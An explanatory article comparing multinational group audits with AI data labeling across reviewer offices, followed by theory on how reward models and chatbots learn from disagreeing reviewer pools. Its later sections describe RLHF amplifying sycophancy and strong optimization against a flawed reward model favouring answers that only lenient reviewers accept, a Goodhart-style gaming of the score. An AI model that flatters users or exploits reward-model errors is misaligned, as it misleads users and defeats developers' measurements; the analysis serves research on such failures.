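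A numerical limit also lets anyone see when somebody ignores it. Downey and Bedard (2019), in *Coordination and Communication Challenges in Global Group Audits*, mention a Canadian component auditor who cited local conditions for using a limit four times higher than the lead auditor had prescribed. The file showed this threshold shift as a number, whereas a moderation office that tolerates four times as much abuse leaves no such record.

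When the auditors in Warsaw finish, they must tell the lead auditor in Chicago whether they did the requested work and describe any suspected fraud, weak internal controls and signs that managers slanted the figures. They must list every error above a reporting threshold, which the lead auditor must set no higher than an amount that would be clearly trivial for the group. US rules also require them to affirm in writing that their work followed the lead auditor's instructions.

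The report is mostly a summary. The evidence is in the working papers, the detailed record of what the auditors tested and found, and the lead auditor in Chicago decides whether to read more of them. Sometimes the rules prevent this. Downey and Bedard note that China forbids taking audit working papers out of the country, and that component auditors in Belgium are not allowed to give theirs to lead auditors outside the European Union. In such cases the lead auditor may have to judge a conclusion from a description of the evidence.

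Someone from the lead team in Chicago may also visit. The international standard leaves the form of supervision to the lead auditor's judgment. In 58% of the audits that Downey and Bedard studied, a manager or partner from the lead team had gone to the component auditor's location. Visits were equally common in audits that went well and audits that went badly. They may still help, because lead auditors may be more likely to travel where they expect trouble.

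If the Warsaw team's work is inadequate, the Chicago team must decide what else to test and who should do it. The lead partner then signs the opinion, which doesn't normally mention the component auditors. In rare cases, though, US rules let a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm and disclose how much of the accounts that firm audited.

### What goes wrong between offices

Most failures in these audits seem to involve lateness, poor documentation and missed instructions more than different standards. Downey and Bedard asked senior managers at Big Four firms in the United States to describe 147 audits they had helped lead. About half had serious coordination problems, and the other half had few. The table shows how often some problems occurred in the difficult group.

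| Problem | Share of difficult audits |
|---|---|
| Component auditors finished late | 58% |
| Documentation or open questions were unclear | 53% |
| Component auditors reported important matters late | 42% |
| Work did not always follow the instructions | 31% |
| Lead and component auditors assessed risks differently | 12% |

Only the last row clearly describes two teams judging the same thing differently. Some of the departures from instructions may have been deliberate, as with the Canadian materiality limit, but the survey doesn't separate those from accidental ones.

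The managers rated language and cultural barriers only slightly higher for the difficult audits. The smoother audits differed in their component teams, which knew US rules and the client's industry better, had more experience with the client, and changed less from year to year. In 75% of the smooth audits the component team had no new staff, compared with 54% of the difficult ones. In a statistical model that included all of these factors, the component team's knowledge, experience and stability were each associated with a lower chance of difficulty, while electronic tools and joint meetings made no overall difference.

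Scripting the work in advance, so that the offices needed to talk less, helped in audits of groups with a complex global structure and may have hurt in simpler ones. In complex groups, which had many units and local legal audits alongside the group audit, the predicted chance of a difficult audit fell from 82% with little scripting to 45% with a lot. In simpler groups it rose from 18% to 49%. One possible reason is that a lead auditor with many teams can't talk to each of them often enough, while one with few teams can, and loses something by relying on a script.

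Downey and Westermann (2021), in *Challenging Global Group Audits*, surveyed and interviewed US lead auditors, so the evidence comes only from their side. When something went wrong, the lead auditors almost exclusively blamed component auditors, whom they described as unable or unwilling to comply, or as having misread the instructions because of poor English or a different interpretation of the standards. Downey and Westermann call this view ethnocentric.

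The Chinese component auditors whom Zhu and Phang interviewed gave a different account. All 14 stressed the importance of following the instructions in detail, and some complained that the instructions didn't fit local conditions. One manager described pulling samples by hand from dozens of paper invoices of 100 pages each, because the Americans wanted detailed tests even at a small subsidiary. Neither side is neutral, so a company that asks only its headquarters staff why an overseas office departs from the standard will probably hear that the overseas office is at fault.

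### Whether the accounts suffer

Complaints about a difficult audit don't show that the accounts were wrong. Burke and colleagues looked instead at restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. About 5.6% of the companies in their sample had one. Neither the presence of a component auditor nor the number of them made a significant difference to the likelihood of a restatement.

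The amount of work component auditors did made more difference. Among companies with at least one component auditor, the estimated likelihood of a restatement was 54% higher at the 75th percentile of component auditors' share of the hours than at the 25th. Starting from the sample's average of 5.6%, that increase would raise the likelihood to about 8.6%. Audits with a larger share of component auditor hours also took longer and cost more.

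Companies with large foreign operations are harder to audit whoever does the work, so the component auditors may not be the cause of restatements. Burke and colleagues controlled for several measures of complexity and compared 376 pairs of similar audits with high and low shares of foreign work. Among the pairs, the link between foreign work and restatements persisted, but it was weaker and no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

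The next comparison gives more insight into why dispersed work goes wrong. Restatements were more likely when component auditors worked in distant time zones or in countries with low English proficiency, although the English result was again statistically weak. An eight-hour time difference makes it harder to settle a question before a deadline, but has no obvious connection with a country's standards of evidence. Work by more competent component auditors, judged by their certified staff and their experience in the client's industry, was not associated with more restatements, even in those countries.

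The finding about English seems to contradict Downey and Bedard's survey. Burke and colleagues suggest that senior managers in the United States mostly talk to the managers of component teams, so they may not notice language problems lower down. If so, an AI company that relies on video calls with a vendor's team leaders could misjudge how well the reviewers understand its guidelines.

Australian companies disclose how much they pay each auditor, which gives another measure of who does the work. *Involvement of Component Auditors in Multinational Group Audits* (Carson, Simnett and colleagues, 2021) found that component auditors improved audit quality as long as the lead auditor did a substantial part of the work, but that quality fell beyond a certain level of delegation. The Australian and US results suggest that local knowledge is useful but that a lead auditor who delegates too much loses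 control of the result.

### When "probable" means different things

Teams that communicate well can still apply the same rule differently, because accounting rules often express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Timothy Doupnik and Martin Richter asked accountants in the United States and Germany what probabilities they attached to expressions such as "probable" and "remote" in international accounting standards. The two groups gave significantly different answers for some expressions. Some German translations also didn't convey the same probability as the English originals. Doupnik and Edson Riccio later found differences between accountants in the United States and Brazil.

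Suppose a company must record a liability if it will "probably" lose a lawsuit, and its lawyers put the chance of losing at 65%. An accountant who takes "probable" to mean more than 50% records the liability, while one who takes it to mean more than 70% leaves it out. Both have followed the rule as written. If one country's accountants always use the higher figure, the result is a threshold shift that following the rule more closely won't remove.

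A definition can remove disagreement about what "probable" means. The international standard on such liabilities defines it as more likely than not, so a 65% chance qualifies. Accountants can still disagree about whether the chance is 65% or 45%. The studies measured how people read phrases in a questionnaire, so they don't show how often real accounts differ because of how accountants read these phrases. But they suggest that reviewers in different countries may interpret a guideline phrase like "likely to cause harm" differently.

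Nolder and Riley (2014) reviewed earlier research in *Effects of Differences in National Culture on Auditors' Judgments and Decisions* and listed several areas in which culture may affect auditors: judgments of probability, confidence, decisions about risk, handling of conflict and ethical judgments. They recommend that researchers look for explanations beyond national cultural traits.

Some of those explanations lie in the companies being audited. *International Consistency* (2010), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists differences in record keeping, secrecy, the strength of the courts and the power of managers. It adds that demanding formal documents could harm businesses in places where commercial relationships depend on trust.

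A Chinese audit manager in Zhu and Phang's study said that managers at Chinese companies often bypass control procedures to save time. "We don't think lack of a signature is a big deal," the auditor explained, because what mattered was finding the real risks. An American lead auditor testing whether managers approve each sale might treat the missing signature as a failure. The Chinese auditors aren't necessarily more lenient in general, and may be stricter about something the Americans overlook. This looks more like item-by-pool disagreement than a threshold shift, so telling the Chinese team to be stricter about everything wouldn't resolve it.

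### How detailed instructions affect judgment

More detailed instructions are the obvious way to hold teams to one standard, but they may make auditors less thorough. Downey and Bedard cite earlier management research, not about auditors, in which standard procedures reduced the motivation of people used to working independently. Zhu and Phang tested whether auditors who work through a list stop thinking about its purpose.

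The researchers gave senior auditors an invented case about the Chinese branch of a hardware company and asked what evidence they would collect on its controls over sales and cash. All the auditors received the usual detailed instructions from a fictional US lead. Half also received a short prompt to write down a duty they had toward the group's audit opinion and one way to fulfill it when collecting evidence. The researchers then counted the valid pieces of evidence each auditor listed.

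A further experiment varied the instructions. Some auditors had to think specifically about each control and list how it could be inadequate, while others had to think broadly about all the controls together and list why they could be inadequate.

| Auditors and instructions | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 59 in China, usual instructions | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 42 in Australia, usual instructions | 2.3 | 4.6 |
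| 47 in China, think about each control | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| 47 in China, think about all controls together | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Without the prompt, auditors who thought broadly listed about 60% more evidence than those who thought about one control at a time. The prompt more than made up for this difference. It also had a larger effect than nationality, since the Chinese and Australian auditors who received the usual instructions differed by less than one item on average. (The two groups weren't matched, so even that gap may not be due to nationality.)

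The experiments didn't compare long instructions with short ones, so they don't show that long ones are worse. The difference in the last experiment came from a sentence about how to think. A longer list of evidence also isn't always better, and the auditors were planning an imaginary audit without a deadline. Zhu and Phang suggest that lead auditors add a reminder of what their detailed instructions are for, rather than drop them.

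Detailed guidelines worked very well for the annotators in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but their task was different from that of Zhu and Phang's auditors. The annotators had to put a given post into one of two categories, and a rule that settles more cases leaves less to disagree about. The auditors had to think of things that might be wrong, and nobody can list all of those in advance. Testers who try to provoke bad answers from a chatbot face much the same problem. A long checklist might make their reports more alike but leave the same failures undiscovered in every office.

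### What outside inspectors find

Regulators inspect a selection of files from completed audits. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) lists these rates for the six largest US firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
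|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The rate for the Big Four fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits improved or the inspections changed. EY credits its $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the inspectors were working under a mostly new board and a reconstituted inspection program. The regulator had also lost part of its budget under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration, according to Ellis's *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection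 reports of Canadian accounting firms* (2026).

Inspectors can become stricter or more lenient over time. To check whether this has happened since 2023, the PCAOB could have its current inspectors regrade some files from that year without knowing the earlier verdicts. Meta faces the same uncertainty when new training for its labelers changes its estimate of how common nudity is on Instagram.

Inspection results outside the United States have been getting worse. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members about inspections of the same six networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of inspected audits of listed companies had at least one finding in the 2025 survey, which covers 52 jurisdictions. The rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 but has risen every year since. IFIAR aims to reduce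 it to 24% by 2027, according to the Swiss regulator's summary, FAOA's *Report IFIAR «2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings»* (2026).

The figures in the table imply a combined rate of about 12.5% for the six US firms in 2025. IFIAR's rate is nearly three times as high, but the gap is not a reliable measure of differences in audit quality. IFIAR counts any significant deficiency in meeting auditing standards, which differs slightly from the PCAOB's measure. Regulators also tend to pick risky audits, and may differ in which ones they pick and how harshly they grade them. Each regulator mostly inspects its own country's firms, so the data are nested, like the content that Manila and Warsaw moderate in separate languages.

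These rates also cover whole audits, most of which may have involved little or no foreign work. The figures for group audits are older. In 2013 the PCAOB inspected work that foreign network firms had done for lead auditors and found significant deficiencies in more than 40% of it. IFIAR's members reported deficiencies in 11% of the group audits they inspected in 2016. The two rates measure different things, and both predate the revised rules, so they can't show whether those rules have made component auditors more consistent.

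### How far the comparison with AI review holds

Some of the controls in a group audit would take far too long for data labeling. An auditor may spend days on one judgment and then document it so that an experienced outsider can follow the reasoning. The TikTok moderator described earlier had at most a minute per video, and a written justification would often take longer than the decision. A company could still require a monthly report from each office on the cases its reviewers disagreed about and the rules they found unclear, much as Warsaw's auditors report to Chicago.

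Auditors also have to resolve their disagreements, because they must issue a single opinion. If the Chicago team thinks an entry is wrong and the Warsaw team thinks it is right, they discuss it and gather more evidence rather than voting or averaging their answers, and the lead partner makes the final decision. A company that trains a model on millions of labels can do this for very few of them. It uses an aggregation rule for the rest, and may never learn that two offices disagreed.

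Auditors also have more to lose than reviewers of AI data. US filings now name any component auditor who does at least 5% of the hours, and a bad inspection can damage a career. Zhu and Phang found that their prompt made auditors more worried about regulators, which partly explained why they listed more evidence. Reviewers of AI data have no comparable regulator and are often not allowed to say which company they work for, so there is little reason to expect the same prompt to work on them. The advantages of an experienced, stable team seem more likely to carry over, since they don't depend on fear of regulators.

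AI companies can compare their offices more easily than audit firms can. Companies hardly ever pay two firms to audit the same subsidiary separately, so nobody can calculate a cross-kappa for Warsaw and Manila from real audits, and researchers have to use invented cases like the hardware company's. An AI company can send the same thousand comments to both offices for a modest sum, or mix in gold items with known answers.

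Materiality is the part of auditing that AI companies should be most careful about borrowing. An investor cares about the group's total, so a lead auditor can reasonably ignore an error in Malta that is trivial for the group. But a Maltese user of a social network is affected by the error rate in Maltese, which the average across all languages can hide. If Maltese makes up 0.1% of posts and the filter gets half of them wrong, those errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate.

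## What does theory predict a model will learn from reviewers who disagree?

In theory, random mistakes by reviewers mostly weaken what a model learns, while systematic disagreement between reviewer pools can change which answers it learns to prefer. No lead partner settles these disagreements, as one would in an audit, so their effect depends on the mathematics of training.

The worked examples below use invented numbers. Most rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two answers' scores determines how often reviewers prefer one to the other.

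### Random mistakes

Suppose a share p of reviewers prefer answer X to answer Y, but everyone clicks on the wrong answer with probability e. The share of choices that go to X is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The first part of the sum comes from people who prefer X and click on it, and the second from people who prefer Y but click on X by mistake. With an error rate of 20%, a 90% preference for X appears in the data as 74%. The gap between the two learned scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but X still has the higher score. Mistakes like these don't reverse the order as long as people click correctly more than half the time.

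The smaller gap matters in the next step, when developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. They usually also penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known ideal solution to this problem:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λr)

Here r is an answer's score and λ is how strongly the developers optimize for that score. If the chatbot originally gave X and Y equally often and λ is 1, it will give X 90% of the time after training on accurate choices and 74% of the time after training on the noisy ones. Raising λ to 2.1 when training on the noisy choices would bring X back to 90%.

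No single λ corrects every gap, because mistakes shrink large gaps more than small ones. A 99% preference appears as 79%, which cuts the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. The reward model then barely distinguishes an answer that almost everyone prefers from one that most people prefer.

Ranking the answers correctly is still enough for training to improve the chatbot on average, as Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They assume that the majority prefers the truly better answer in every pair, that the data cover every pair, and that the original chatbot could produce every answer. Their proof also covers reviewers who tend to pick whichever answer appears first, because shuffling the answers turns this habit into random error. In the experiments of *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models were fairly robust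 to flipped labels, although their predicted preferences moved toward 50%. A developer who knows the error rate can also adjust the training formula for it, as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does.

All this depends on mistakes being equally common for all answers. Suppose reviewers compare a short answer and a long one with the same reference answer. They prefer the short one to the reference 80% of the time and misclick in 5% of its comparisons. They prefer the long one 90% of the time but misclick in 20% of its comparisons because it is tiring to read. The short answer then wins 77% of its comparisons and the long one only 74%, so the reward model wrongly ranks the short answer higher.

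More data also can't remove a bias that a whole pool shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that lasting stress could cause such a bias. For example, reviewers in one office might come to favor comforting answers after months of distressing work. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence that it happens in preference data.

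### Stricter and more lenient pools

A threshold shift disappears when one reviewer compares two answers, because the reviewer adds the same leniency a to each answer's quality q:

(q_X + a) − (q_Y + a) = q_X − q_Y

The order also stays the same if the reviewer stretches the scale, for instance by giving mostly the highest and lowest scores, because stretching multiplies the difference between scores by a positive number.

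A reviewer's strictness or leniency does not cancel out of an absolute rating. Suppose answer X deserves a 5 and answer Y a 4. A strict reviewer who rates everything one point low gives X a 4, and a lenient one who rates everything one point high gives Y a 5. A model trained on these two ratings learns that Y is better. If both reviewers had rated both answers, X would have averaged 5 and Y 4. Threshold shifts therefore distort ratings most when different pools rate different items.

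Reviewers can differ widely in how they use a rating scale. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the same outputs and gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. In the same study, annotators agreed somewhat more when their rankings were based on comparisons. Each annotator's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings based on ratings.

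Comparisons help most with borderline items. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) gives the example of a photo of someone half smiling. People may disagree about whether to label it a smile, but they can easily say it is less of a smile than a broad grin.

Comparisons determine score differences only between answers to the same prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. A reward model trained on comparisons may therefore rank the answers to each prompt correctly and still score a harmless answer to one prompt below a dangerous answer to another. A company that wants to block every answer below a fixed cutoff needs ratings or accept-or-reject decisions, which threshold shifts do affect.

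### Pools that prefer different answers

Item-by-pool disagreement doesn't cancel in comparisons. Suppose Pool A makes 60% of the comparisons between X and Y, and its reviewers value X two points more than Y. Pool B makes the other 40%, and its reviewers value Y four points more than X. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Pool A's reviewers choose X 88.1% of the time and Pool B's choose it 1.8% of the time. The combined share is

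0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6%

The reward model therefore gives X a slightly higher score. But if a point of value means the same in both pools, Y is better on average, because X's average advantage over Y is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. The error comes from the S-shape of the formula. Pool B's preference is twice as strong as Pool A's, but the share choosing the preferred answer rises only from 88% in Pool A to 98% in Pool B.

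The company can change the result just by dividing the work differently.

| Pool A's share of comparisons | Choices that go to X | Average value of X minus Y |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62.2% | +0.2 |
| 60% | 53.6% | −0.4 |
| 50% | 44.9% | −1.0 |

The reward model scores X higher whenever Pool A makes more than about 56% of the comparisons, but X has the higher average value only above 67%. Between those figures, the model's ranking is wrong by this standard. The ranking would switch at 56% even if nobody changed their mind. If Pool B's contractor lost some staff and Pool A took over their work, the chatbot could start to favor a different answer even though its users still wanted the same things.

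"Average value" here means the average across the reviewers who made the comparisons. If 60% of the comparisons come from Pool A but only 30% of users share its preferences, even a perfect average of the reviewers' values would not match the users' average. The company could weight the comparisons to match its users if it knew which pool made each one.

A company that does not record each reviewer's pool can't tell this disagreement from indifference, because reviewers who all found X and Y nearly equal would produce the same 53.6%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three are necessary. If the company records the pool, it can see the 88.1% and the 1.8% separately and recover both gaps. This only works for the groups it recorded, so it wouldn't reveal a disagreement within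 Pool A, such as one between older and younger reviewers.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) suggests using how long people take to choose as another clue to their preferences. It uses a psychological model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a boundary, so they tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which seems doubtful for reviewers in different offices. Reviewers with a demanding quota may learn to decide on less evidence, and their hurried choices would then look like strong preferences.

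Real disagreements can be large enough to hide which answer is best. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three annotators scored eight AI systems, and their scores would still have conflicted after correcting for how strictly each one scored. They disagreed so much about particular systems that the average scores could not show which system was best.

### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers the reviewers see. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects reviewers' choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who made the choice. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

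Suppose Pool A again makes 60% of the comparisons and ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst. Pool B makes 40% and ranks them Y, Z, X. Assume that no reviewer makes mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest score, so the chatbot learns to give Y, although 60% of reviewers prefer X to either alternative. Nobody thinks Z is the best answer, but if the company removed it from the data, the chatbot would learn to give X instead.

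The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer whatever score fits best. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons for each prompt and have to generalize from similar ones, so we shouldn't expect them to follow the Borda count exactly. But the problem arises even with the unusually good data that the proof assumes.

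Reviewers can also manipulate the Borda count by lying about their preferences. If Pool A's reviewers pretended to like Y least, Y would win only 40% of its comparisons with Z. Its Borda count would fall to 40%, Z's would rise to 50%, and Pool A's favorite, X, would win with 60%. Paid reviewers have little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers on a political question might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks answers by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. These conditions describe much reviewer noise reasonably well, but not a pool whose reviewers feel strongly about a few particular answers.

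One example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons will rank average values wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't contain enough information to determine those averages.

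Numerical ratings do record how strong a preference is. A model that minimizes the squared error of its predictions learns the average rating, so in the example with two answers it would correctly prefer Y. Developers therefore have to choose between comparisons, which cancel threshold shifts but understate strong preferences, and ratings, which capture strong preferences but also include threshold shifts. Having both pools rate every answer would solve part of this problem, because each pool's shift would then affect all answers equally. However, a pool that spreads its ratings more widely would still have too much influence on the average.

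Numerical ratings can be useful even when reviewers use the scale very differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves, without assuming anything about how each reviewer distorts the scale, that some methods using the scores do better than any method using only the rankings they imply.

### How much users can lose

A chatbot trained on pooled comparisons can be much worse for its users than the best one possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much worse. In their model, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more consistently users choose the answer they value more.

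They measure the loss by "distortion", the average value of the best possible chatbot divided by the average value of the trained one. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the value they could have had. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. In the worst case, users then get 43% of the value they could have had, no matter how much data the company collects.

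For example, suppose 19% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A, and the second chooses it about 39% of the time because its preference is weak. A therefore wins about half of its comparisons with any other answer. The other answers also win about half of theirs, so the data don't show that A has a higher average value (0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others).

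The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has a weaker guarantee. If training doesn't limit how far the chatbot can move from its original behavior, RLHF's distortion is at most D squared, or about 5.5 in the example, and Gölz and colleagues show that it can exceed D. With the usual limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β.

That happens when the answers reviewers compare differ from those the chatbot can realistically give. Suppose the chatbot gives A or B and almost never C, but nearly all the comparisons involve C. The reward model then fits the comparisons with C closely and may get the order of A and B wrong, although that is the only order that matters. If the company also selects pairs so that certain answers tend to appear together, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

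An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee, D, in all these cases. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in direct comparisons. In the three-answer example, this keeps Z from influencing the result, and the method would choose X, the majority's favorite. But it would also choose X in the example with two pools and two answers, where X wins 53.6% of comparisons but Y has the higher average value.

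These bounds describe worst-case populations, so they aren't forecasts for any real chatbot. They also assume that everyone has the same β, that values are comparable between people, and that the people making comparisons are a random sample of users. The last assumption is the least realistic for companies that hire reviewers in a few cities. If reviewers and users want different things, the loss could exceed the bounds.

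### When language determines the reviewer

So far, the reward model has had no information about which pool made a comparison. Routing by language changes this, because the prompt's language indicates the pool. Suppose Pool A reviews everything in English and Pool B everything in Polish, with the same preferences as before. The model then no longer has to average conflicting comparisons. It can fit both pools perfectly by scoring X two points above Y in English and four points below Y in Polish. The chatbot will favor X when asked in English and Y when asked the same question in Polish.

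If prompts in both languages were instead assigned at random to bilingual reviewers from both pools, with Pool A making 60% of the comparisons in each language, X would win 53.6% of the time in both. The reward model would learn a single standard that favors X only slightly and matches neither pool.

A model that learns from accept-or-reject decisions can also learn separate standards from a threshold shift that follows language. Suppose the Manila office removes comments with a severity above 3 and the Warsaw office removes those above 4. A classifier trained on both offices' decisions can learn a cutoff of 3 for Tagalog and 4 for Polish. If the company instead assigned all comments at random, reviewers would remove about half of the comments with a severity between 3 and 4, in both languages. The classifier would learn to treat those comments as uncertain, and the company would have to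 choose a single cutoff deliberately.

With comparisons, uniform shifts cancel, so only item-by-pool disagreement can create separate standards.

Routing also hides whether Polish users want different answers or Warsaw's reviewers just have unusual tastes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding, because the same factor affects both which prompts people judge and how they judge them. They regard random assignment across a representative population as the gold standard, because then the reviewers of one kind of prompt don't differ systematically from the reviewers of another.

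They demonstrated the problem on a dataset in which some choices were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and told their reward models which goal applied to each choice. When the training data always paired ordinary requests with the helpfulness goal and dangerous requests with the harmlessness goal, the models did well on those combinations. When the goals were swapped, accuracy fell just below 55%, barely better than guessing. The models did better when the training data included some of the swapped combinations. By analogy, a company whose Warsaw reviewers have never judged an English prompt can't expect a model to predict what they would say about one, even if the company labels every comparison with the office that made it.

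A reward model's scores are harder to predict in languages that no pool reviewed. The Polish and English data don't determine how it should score an answer in Czech. It might follow the Polish standard because the languages are similar, or the English one because English dominates its training data. The theory of preference learning usually treats each prompt separately, so it provides little basis for predicting which standard the model will follow.

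Topic can have the same effect as language, since a model can usually recognize a question about religion. If one office reviews most religious material, the model can learn that office's standard for religion and another office's standard for everything else. If the company instead assigns prompts by time of day, the text gives few clues about which office reviewed them, and the model averages the offices' preferences as before.

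Learning separate standards can benefit users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe two equally large groups who want opposite answers. Each person values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any chatbot that treats everyone alike provides an average value of 0.5, while one that recognizes the groups can give each its preferred answer and reach 1.

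They prove that, with enough data, a single chatbot can meet the bound D for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. A group whose members share a favorite answer can do better, with a distortion close to 1. In a test that simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

The guarantee for a group weakens as its share of the data shrinks. The main part of the possible error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's number of comparisons, so it is ten times as large for a language with 0.1% of the comparisons as for one with 10%. Speakers of small languages would therefore benefit least from having their own standard.

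Brodkey and colleagues also assume that each group's comparisons come from the people the chatbot will serve. Routing by language doesn't ensure this. Kenyans review many Kiswahili posts from Tanzania, for example, so a model trained on their decisions could learn a Kenyan standard and apply it to Tanzanians.

### When developers optimize strongly

Strong optimization can make a chatbot almost always give an answer that only a slim majority of reviewers' choices favored. In the example with two pools, 53.6% of choices went to X, which corresponds to a gap of 0.14 between the scores. If the chatbot originally gave X and Y equally often, it will give X 53.6% of the time at λ = 1, 81% at λ = 10 and 99% at λ = 30, where pool B's preference has almost disappeared from its answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse".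 Even at λ = 1, the chatbot matches the reviewers' shares only if it gave both answers equally often before training.

More worryingly, the chatbot could learn to give answers that only the most lenient pool accepts. For this to happen, that pool must not only accept some of these answers but like them much more than the answers every pool accepts.

Shapira and colleagues derived a condition for such amplification in their work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. The same mathematics applies to any trait of an answer. Let g be 1 if only the lenient pool accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Optimization then changes the share of such answers by

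Cov(g, exp(λr)) / E[exp(λr)]

where the covariance and the average, E, refer to the chatbot's original answers. The share rises if exp(λr) is higher on average for the disputed answers than for the rest. Because the exponential function grows so fast, a few disputed answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones.

Suppose 90% of the chatbot's original answers are acceptable to everyone and score 1. The other 10% are acceptable only to the lenient pool. Most of these score 0, but one in ten scores 3 because that pool finds it so useful.

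| Optimization strength λ | Share of answers that only the lenient pool accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 82% |

Mild optimization reduces the share of disputed answers, because their average score is only 0.3, but strong optimization makes them dominate. A developer who tested the chatbot only after mild optimization would conclude that the training was making it safer.

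Something similar happens if the company leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates several answers to each prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one. The share of disputed answers falls from 10% with one answer to 3% with the best of two, then rises to 10% with the best of ten and 63% with the best of 100.

These figures assume disputed answers can score two points above the rest, which requires them to win 88% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. If strict reviewers always reject them, the lenient pool must make at least 88% of those comparisons. This could happen if the company routes a risky topic almost entirely to one office. If the strict pool made half of the comparisons, the disputed answers could not win more than half, and optimization would not favor them. Sending some of the riskiest prompts to every pool is therefore a strong protection in this model.

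Averaging numerical ratings protects less well. If both pools rate an ordinary answer 4, but the strict pool rates a disputed answer 2 and the lenient pool rates it 7, the disputed answer has the higher average, 4.5 to 4, even though both pools rated it equally often.

Errors in the reward model can have the same effect as an overenthusiastic pool. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the effects of optimizing a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, so that extreme errors are very rare, the measure remains useful for a long time, though it becomes less so as optimization continues. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest-scoring options can be worse than those with somewhat lower scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that,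 under similar conditions, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields answers no better on average than random ones.

Both results assume that the error is independent of the answer's true quality, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the harm can be far greater if it isn't. Ratings on a seven-point scale can't be wrong by more than six points, but a reward model's scores have no such limit. Extreme errors are therefore more likely to come from the model's scores for unfamiliar answers than from any pool's ratings.

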